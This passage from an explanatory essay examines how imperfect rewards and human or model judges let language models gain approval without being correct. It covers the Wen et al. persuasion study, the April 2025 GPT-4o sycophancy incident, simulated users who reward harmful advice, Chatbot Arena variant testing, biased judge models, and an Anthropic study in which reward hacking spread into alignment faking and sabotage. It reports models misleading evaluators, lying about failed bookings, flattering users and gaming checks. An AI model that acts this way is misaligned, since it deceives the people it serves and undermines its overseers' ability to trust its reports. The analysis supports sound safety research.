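These results alone would not prove that the reward caused the problem, because any reinforcement learning might make a model's writing more polished and its mistakes harder to find. Wen and colleagues therefore trained further models with correctness as the reward and had people evaluate them on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. With this accurate reward, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than under the imperfect rewards.

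This control is most informative for programming, where the two rewards differed only in the number of tests a program had to pass. Evaluators of programs from the model trained on all the tests also became more confident and better calibrated. In question answering, the control changed two things at once, because the new reward was accurate but also scored only the chosen option, not the argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A reward that also marked down invented evidence would have been a better comparison, but someone would have had to check the evidence.

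### Stories cut short

The most serious objection concerns the question-answering task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that when they tried to build on the study, their trained model chose the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the training code, which cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it rated 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened ones. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story.

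A reward model that cannot check an answer can only score how convincing the argument for it sounds. The policy could rarely work out the right answer, so writing more convincing arguments was almost the only way for it to score higher.

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment for the general reward. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to about 72%. They give the starting accuracy as 49% in one place and 36% in another. They conclude that the missing text entirely caused the original result.

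Their own check does not support the word "entirely". When they cut the stories again and kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The older model or the original instructions must therefore have contributed. Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, so it excludes a policy that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is the result Wen and colleagues reported.

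According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check long texts. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never says this, though its appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story. A reward that can't detect errors is realistic, since people often rate answers without checking the sources. A policy that can't read the text it is asked about is much less realistic, and developers would normally fix that problem.

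The question-answering figures are therefore evidence of what happens when a policy can improve its arguments but not its accuracy. They are a poor estimate of what RLHF usually does. Chandna and colleagues used no human evaluators, so they did not test whether people found the wrong answers more convincing. Their corrected policy still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would accept those answers.

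The programming result is less in doubt. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the policy usually received the whole problem, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment. The control, which was trained on all the tests, probably had the same limits. If so, the limits cannot explain why its programs misled people less. The main doubt is how far the result applies to reward models, since the reward here was a rule written to imitate evaluators' habits.

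### Short checks and newer models

Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read a text of nearly 4,000 words, so three minutes is not enough. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their results don't show how much of the effect would remain if people had longer to check. More time would presumably help a good deal with the questions, because people without a time limit produced the answers that count as correct. But many of the ratings that developers collect are even more hurried. Wen and colleagues mention anonymous users who spend about a minute on an evaluation.

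The models were also small and are now old. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, which limits how far approval can exceed correctness. If 95% of outputs are correct, the gap is at most 5 points, even if evaluators accept every wrong output. The remaining mistakes may be harder to find, though, and their rarity doesn't help someone who relies on one.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the human evaluation with newer models. The closest recent evidence comes from other kinds of evaluator. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained newer models on a judge model's verdicts. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Training on true correctness produced no such rise. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the models' reasoning. When reasoning was allowed, more than 80% of answers were correct,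 and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was about 9 points, compared with 74. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, and made misleading language more common. These figures measure how answers were worded and rated, not whether people came to believe more false ones.

### Running the code, and asking more people

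The programming evaluators could run the code but still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after RLHF. Wen and colleagues had no comparison group that couldn't run the code, so the benefit of running it is unknown. The program that passed four easy tests suggests that the choice of tests matters more than the ability to run them. Evaluators would probably have caught it with a few of the harder official tests, but in ordinary work someone has to write such tests first.

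Asking several people helps with mistakes they do not share. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, and majority verdicts 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine did better, at 87.7%, but people were better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest (71.3% against 60.5%). Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

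They then gave people help from the same fact-checker, in ten versions. Showing only search results and quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. This evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. When people also saw the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation, they relied on it too much. The advantage of showing only evidence disappeared as people gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help then made them less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance with suggested answers, which raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right but brought no clear gain where it was wrong.

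### Critiques and debates

Evaluators could also ask a model to look for faults in the answer. Jain and colleagues summarise earlier work on CriticGPT, a model that helps people find bugs in code. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Wen and colleagues add that researchers have rarely tested such aids on errors subtle enough to mislead.

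Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared one-sided and two-sided explanations. They showed people answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The people had studied these subjects at school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Some saw only the answer, some also saw an argument for it, and others saw arguments for and against. Their figures imply these rates of acceptance:

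| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 57% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Seeing an argument for the answer mostly made people accept more answers, while adding an argument against it seemed to help them reject wrong ones. Palod and colleagues had only 25 people in each group, with eight problems each, so a difference of seven points could be due to chance. They also say explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but in their results this share was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation.

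In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one of the two statements, the share showed no clear change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final shares differ by about nine points, but that comparison is less certain than the improvement within the debate group because the 507 people were spread over five experiments. The highest accuracy, 65.3%, came from groups of judges whose votes were weighted.

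*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate was better than a single adviser, in a study of claims about COVID-19. People's final judgements had a correlation of 0.41 with the truth after debates and 0.20 after advice. Earlier results, which Carro and colleagues review, were mixed. Short debates did not help people answer questions from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues used, but debate did help when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not.

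The single adviser resembles Wen and colleagues' question-answering model, which argued for one option with no opponent. An opponent could have pointed out that the economic studies were invented. But Carro and colleagues' debaters were following instructions and had not been trained to win these judges' votes. Developers who train debaters on the judge's verdicts again reward models for persuading the judge, this time on both sides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied such training with a machine as judge. A debater could learn to point out a mistake, or to exploit the judge's blind spots, more easily than to convince the judge of the right solution.

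## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts. People who use a chatbot have no such reason to check an answer before clicking thumbs-up. In April 2025, OpenAI used such clicks to help train a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model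 receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

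An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one. The thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher, and some other change adds 0.3 in its favour. The frank answer still scores higher if only one of these is added, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, although the primary signal hasn't changed. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it says that each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own.

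### What the tests found before release

The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and its written principles discourage it.

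OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the test results. It released the model because users who tried it had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured which answers people preferred, how much they used the model, and the same kind of clicks that had helped train it. The warning came from testers whose task included comparing the model's behaviour with OpenAI's principles.

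### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI knows first-hand when it released the model, which reward it added, what the tests found and why it went ahead, but it is less certain what caused the sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, without qualification. The longer account, published on 2 May, called the explanation an early assessment. It said the changes "may have" contributed and user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

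Restoring the old model didn't identify the cause either, because it removed all the changes at once. A better test would compare the same model trained with and without the thumbs signal, but neither account reports one. The incident shows that a company can release a sycophantic model after its users have approved of it in a trial. It is weaker evidence that users' clicks made the model sycophantic, and the best support for that claim comes from experiments elsewhere.

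### Why approval and later benefit diverge

The tenant with the forty-page lease could have found the mistake in the summary by reading the lease. Someone who asks whether to resign tomorrow may be unable to judge the answer even after reading it carefully, because the result depends on the next few months. They may give a supportive answer a thumbs-up in April because it is pleasant to read, and nobody goes back to change that rating if the plan fails in the autumn.

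Harm can also build up over many answers that are each harmless. One encouraging reply to a lonely person may be kind, but after several hundred, the person may rely on ChatGPT instead of friends. A reward that scores one answer at a time does not measure this effect. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

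Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide, but it is still a form of approval. If the model has confirmed someone's false belief, that person may be just as satisfied a year later. Ratings given once the outcome is known would help more with the resignation, which has a visible outcome, than with the false belief.

User ratings are still useful for many tasks. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a thumbs-down on code that doesn't run is good evidence about the code. Ratings are least reliable for personal advice, and OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

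### Agreeable answers in 2023

Two years earlier, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had measured the same tendency in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now long out of date (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who suggested a wrong answer, even while saying "I'm really not sure", could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user said they liked it.

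To test whether human judgements encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and then used the features to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also favoured truthful answers. But no feature had an effect of more than about 6 percentage points on the probability that people would prefer an answer.

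They then wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a common misconception, and compared answers that agreed with answers that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the agreeable answer below a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. The agreeable answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The 95% figure therefore measures how far a reward model can go wrong when the false answer is well written and the true one is brief, not how often this happens with ordinary answers.

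People did better when corrections explained the mistake. Crowd-workers without internet access usually preferred these corrections to the agreeable answers, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had stated the misconception themselves, and a user who has just done so may be more inclined to reward agreement.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Picking the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human feedback can't be the only cause. The reward model's clearest fault appeared when the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and picked the best of 4,096 answers on the hardest misconceptions. An ideal evaluator, which always prefers truthful answers, still picked a sycophantic one about 25%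 of the time. The real reward model did so about 75% of the time, so in about half the cases it picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

Five months before the GPT-4o incident, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users simulated by other language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the new clicks and began another round.

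In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to claim it had made the booking. This resembles the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, except that here the model learned to state a falsehood. In another task, users in a therapy-like conversation wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and rewarded support for it, so the model learned to encourage them.

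Few real users would reward that, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage those users and kept giving the other 98% appropriate advice. An example with invented approval rates shows why training produces this behavior. Suppose 70% of ordinary users approve of careful advice and 20% approve of harmful encouragement. Among the vulnerable 2%, the figures are 30% and 90%.

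| Policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Careful advice for everyone | 69.2% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 21.4% |
| Encouragement for the vulnerable 2% only | 70.4% |

In an A/B test, the last policy would score 1.2 points higher than giving everyone careful advice. General tests may not reveal the harm, because their questions don't come from the vulnerable users. When Williams and colleagues ran the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, it scored the same as before training.

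The remedies they tried only partly worked. Adding standard safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice, though it improved scores on the safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. When the researchers let a model trained on the therapy task reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

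The experiment involved no real people. The researchers decided which users would reward harmful advice and wrote hints of this into their descriptions. The model needed some cue to target these users, but it didn't have to be told outright that they were gullible. A model usually has no such cues about the paid rater who will judge its answer, whereas a chatbot that remembers its users has many.

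### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Companies also use people's approval to compare finished models. On Chatbot Arena, which supplied the data for Wen and colleagues' general reward model, visitors vote on answers without seeing which models wrote them. LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. A model that scores 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time.

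Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025. The announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reposted, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the models. That put it second, behind a Google model, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version that people could download was a different model, without the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers, and The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that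 Meta had labelled the model experimental.

The public version was a respectable model, ranking 15th of 101 models at the time on an index of benchmark results in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The index measures different things from votes, so the gap between 2nd and 15th is not all due to style.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before the release. They analysed 2 million comparisons and argued that a few large companies had an unfair advantage because those companies could test many variants and publish only the best score. The researchers acknowledge that some of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

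Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if all the variants are equally good. If 27 identical variants each have a score with a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, by chance. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise an even win rate from 50% to 51.6%. LMArena says the effect disappears as new votes come in after release. It also rejects a claimed gain of over 100 points because that figure came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

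LMArena has the stronger argument on this point, because fresh votes do correct for luck. But it doesn't follow that any sizeable gain must come from real improvement in the model, as LMArena also claims. A variant that wins votes with emojis and long answers will keep winning them from new voters. More votes measure its appeal more accurately, but they don't show whether its answers are more useful.

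Singh and colleagues' other main complaint is that the Arena's data is shared unevenly. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received less than a third. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, not people, so the result is weak evidence about the Arena itself. LMArena also says that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

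Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score and limit private variants, for example to three at a time. LMArena did not promise either. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

Agreement with the user is a flawed measure of sycophancy because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses or fails to challenge something that needs correcting. They applied this distinction to three sets of human preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

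| Source of preferences | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowd-workers) | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to the site) | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | −2.3 |

People generally have only a weak preference for agreement, and much of it is for agreement with users who are right. This makes it less likely that human feedback simply trains models to flatter. But Arena voters clearly favoured agreement when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, where GPT-4o's answers did damage. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study differences in values, slightly favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims. Feedback evidently depends a good deal on who gives it and what developers ask them.

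Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to provoke sycophancy. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, so developers can nearly eliminate it on a test of this kind, but some had not. Models agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% on average) than with those who seemed open to it (14.0%).

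Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in all 14 models. The average increase was 7 points, and the largest was 21.4, in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. These results support OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse. They also show that a model can be more sycophantic with some users than with others without further training.

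The users were invented and the messages were designed to be difficult, so these aren't the rates in ordinary conversations. Each test covered only one reply, whereas dependence develops over months. A language model graded the replies and matched the majority verdict of human graders on 92% of a sample, which makes it more reliable for comparing models whose rates are far apart than for measuring a rate near zero.

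Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and others, published in *Science* in 2026, which found that sycophantic AI weakened people's intentions to act for the good of others and made them more dependent on it. The first finding concerns intentions rather than actions. Thumbs-up ratings would not capture either effect.

### The right to a warm tone

Some people prefer encouragement to criticism, and it can seem paternalistic for a company to decide that they shouldn't have it. OpenAI partly accepted this view after the incident. It said that no single default could suit its 500 million weekly users, so it would let people choose from several personalities.

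Much of this is reasonable. Someone who has just lost a parent may want comfort without a list of practical steps, and comforting them isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition likewise treats acknowledging people's experiences and respecting their real preferences as appropriate.

However, choosing a tone does not mean choosing less accurate answers. The tenant might ask for a friendly summary, but she would still want the right notice period. Developers can find tone and accuracy hard to separate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a possible reason when they asked Claude Opus to write criteria for grading how supportive an answer is. Their request did not mention agreement, but Claude Opus wrote criteria that lowered the scores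 of answers that challenged the user's position.

Neither result means that a warm model has to be inaccurate. A company that offers several personalities could test each on the same factual questions and withhold any that gives worse answers, so that users choose only the tone.

The argument from choice also supports an optional setting better than it supports the April update. A setting changes answers only for the person who picks it, whereas OpenAI's new reward combined many people's clicks and changed the default for everyone, including people who would have preferred a franker model. People who clicked on a pleasant reply had not asked for their clicks to change everyone's default.

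A harder case is the user who knows that a model will take his side and wants it to. There is little reason to refuse him when he is deciding how to decorate his flat. But if he has quarrelled with his sister and wants to hear that he has nothing to apologise for, the answer also affects her. His right to choose the model's tone doesn't settle what it should say about the quarrel.

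## Language models as judges and graders

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' sycophancy tests produced more than 46,000 replies. Grading them by hand at one minute each would have taken about 770 hours, so the researchers used a language model instead.

A judge model is a language model that grades outputs. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and often a list of criteria, and the model writes a verdict or a number. Developers use judge models to test finished systems and to supply the reward in training.

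A test script grades code without a language model, by running it on fixed inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. The script makes the same mistakes every time, and anyone who reads it can see what it checks. A judge model is a learned evaluator, so its standards come from its training as well as its prompt, and nobody can work them out by reading its parameters.

### Speed, cost and written criteria

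Training can require grades faster than people can supply them. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a small model in about four hours on one graphics processor, using about 15,000 grades. At three minutes each, the time that Wen and colleagues' evaluators had, those grades would take people 750 hours of work. Training would have to wait for them, because each round depends on grades for the answers the model has just written.

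A judge model is also easier to redirect than a reward model, because changing its instructions takes a few minutes, while changing what a reward model scores highly takes new comparisons and more training. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early use of this idea. The researchers wrote a short list of principles and had a language model decide which of two answers fitted them better. Its decisions replaced human comparisons about harmfulness, although people still compared answers for helpfulness. Outsiders can read and dispute a list of principles, which is hard to do with the impressions of several dozen labellers.

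On some tasks, a judge model is more accurate than the people it replaces, as the AI fact-checker was in Jain and colleagues' study. A tenant who hasn't read her lease can't correct a summary of it, but a model given the lease might.

The wording of the criteria matters a good deal. Suppose a developer grades lease summaries on a list worth 10 points:

| Criterion | Friendly summary, wrong notice period | Dull summary, right notice period |
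|---|---|---|
| States the notice period (5) | 5 | 5 |
| Covers the deposit (2) | 2 | 2 |
| Uses plain language (2) | 2 | 1 |
| Is short (1) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

The false summary wins because it states a notice period. If the first criterion required the summary to give the period as three months, the false summary would drop to 5 points and lose, but whoever wrote that criterion would need to have read the lease. The developer could instead tell the judge to compare the summary with the lease, but the result would then depend on how well the judge reads forty pages. A warning about an unusual repair clause would get no points in any of these versions, since the list doesn't mention repairs.

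### What a judge takes from its training

Replacing human raters with a judge model may preserve the raters' mistakes. A judge model first learns to predict text that people wrote, which contains associations that hold only roughly, such as the one between a formal style and expertise. It then usually goes through RLHF or similar training, which adds the tastes of raters and users. If they preferred long answers, the judge may score them higher, even when its criteria don't mention length. Criteria written by a model can add more mistakes. For example, Claude Opus wrote criteria for supportive answers that penalised challenging the user.

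Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured several errors of this kind in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a peer-reviewed 2023 NeurIPS paper. GPT-4's verdicts matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. When they padded answers by rewording and repeating points, two weaker judges preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve such problems when asked separately. It accepted wrong answers in only 3 trials when the researchers had it solve each problem first and then showed it that solution while it graded.

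Those judges are long out of date, and newer ones presumably reward simple padding less often. Of the two main errors, the bias toward longer answers can do more harm than the effect of answer order. A developer can cancel the order effect by running the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, but this doesn't remove the length bias, which a policy can learn to exploit.

Agreement with people is a limited test of a judge. A judge that perfectly predicted the verdicts of Wen and colleagues' human evaluators would accept the same wrong answers they did.

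### Legal answers with the answer missing

Sahoo and Shenk examined what happens when a grader rewards only the outward signs of expertise. Their reward was a fixed rule, with no learned evaluator involved. It counted the citations c, legal terms l and words w in each answer and added them up:

$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

The tilde marks a count measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at three in either direction. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

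Sahoo and Shenk used this rule to train Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. They then tested it on 320 other questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it gave one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
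| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell by 0.43, mostly because the model often gave no answer after training, and it is not clear that it got worse at law. If a coin toss had replaced every missing answer, accuracy would have been about 55% before training and 52% after it. Accuracy on the questions the model did answer appeared to improve, but that result rests on about 35 questions, and the same figure fell on a smaller test set.

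The likely cause is a length limit of 256 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words, on every output. The prompt required a final line saying yes or no, but the reward kept rising up to about 308 words. During training, the outputs grew until they reached the limit and left no room for that line. Length had the smallest weight of the three features, and the 86 extra words were worth only about 0.4 points of reward, while the average reward in training rose by about 2.2.

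Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself. Testing the trained model again with a higher limit would help settle this. Their proof that never answering is the best response to such a reward has a weaker conclusion than it sounds, because if the three counts don't depend on whether an answer is present, neither including nor omitting one lowers the reward.

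The researchers had designed a score to flag outputs that look more expert than they are, but it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every output scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good outputs from bad ones. A second check examined the form of the citations. All 12 case names it found in the trained model's outputs on the smaller test set passed, because the check required little more than two names of at least three letters. Only a search of a case database could show whether the cases exist.

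Rewarding correct answers would help, but the size of the reward matters. A bare "yes" scored about −1.1 under the rule, compared with an average of about 1.0 in the second half of training. A correct answer would need to earn more than 2 extra points for a bare correct reply to score as well as a long one that gives no answer. Getting the model to put the answer first in a long reply would take a smaller reward.

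The experiment used one model, one training run and one set of weights, and few developers would use such a crude reward alone. A judge model asked whether the answer was correct would probably have detected that there was no answer. The experiment shows how far training can push a policy toward features that merely accompany good work, but it can't show how often a learned judge rewards those features.

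### A prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary

Wahi reports on a production system that looked for defects and explained its findings, with a learned judge grading the explanations. An optimisation process revised the system's prompt to raise its scores. One revision increased the share of explanations that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision, the share of reported defects that are real, did not change.

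This is a single example from the author's own earlier work, so we can't infer from it how common such failures are, but it does show that they can happen without any change to the model's parameters. Anyone can read a revised prompt and restore the old one, which is an advantage over training. But a one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal, so limiting the size of each revision doesn't limit the change in behaviour the way a KL penalty does.

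A panel of judges, like a group of reward models, can share the same mistakes. Wahi distinguishes two other checks that are easy to confuse. Testing a system on new cases with the same judge shows whether the system has memorised the old ones, but it may still score well by using words the judge favours. A different judge can expose that trick on the old cases, but won't reveal a system that works only on those cases. A developer who wants to rule out both problems needs new cases and a different judge.

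Developers can also plant a test case with a wrong official answer, so that honest work should fail it. If the system passes, it may have gained access to the hidden answers. Coincidence or a fault in the grading program could also explain a pass, so it warrants investigation but doesn't prove cheating.

### Judges that look for cheating

Developers also use judge models to find out whether a system has cheated a test script. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy. They looked for cheating with a judge model, tests hidden from the agents, and a program that detected changes to the test files. They compared all three methods with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

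Hidden tests measure whether a program works, while a judge can read how the agent went about the task. An agent might cheat and still produce a working program, or fail the hidden tests through an honest mistake. It is therefore reasonable to expect a judge to do well here, though clear cases are also the easiest to judge.

Efroni (2026) writes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both judge models and human inspection can be unreliable. The proposed alternative is to build known loopholes into the tasks, so that the environment can record when an agent uses one. This removes the need for judgement, but only for the built-in loopholes. An agent that rarely uses them might still exploit a loophole that nobody had thought of.

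A judge that detects cheating well may also stop doing so if developers use its verdicts as a reward. Training would then favour honest work, but also cheating that the judge misses. In Zhou's experiment, where the policy had little ability to improve its real work, training against a judge mostly produced wrong answers that the judge accepted.

### When cheating in training spreads

So far the damage has affected only the task the faulty grader scored. A model rewarded for cheating might learn to cheat only on that task, or learn something that carries over to other situations.

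In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, in one version by training it on documents written for the purpose. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. Test scripts graded these tasks, and the model learned to cheat them, so the study is evidence about faulty tests and only indirectly about judge models.

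The researchers counted cheating as having started once the model cheated successfully in more than 2% of its attempts in a training step. From about that point, misbehaviour rose on all six evaluations. It did not rise in a comparison run where the researchers used the same tasks but discouraged cheating. The model that had learned to cheat sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself, though the coding tasks had not rewarded it for any of this.

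After safety training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent. More varied safety training worked better.

The most informative remedy was to add a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable in these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, and did so in nearly every attempt, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%, so the cheating itself can't be the whole cause of that misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that cheating was dishonest under the original prompt but an accepted part of the exercise under the new one, and dishonesty goes together with other bad behaviour in the text the model learned from.

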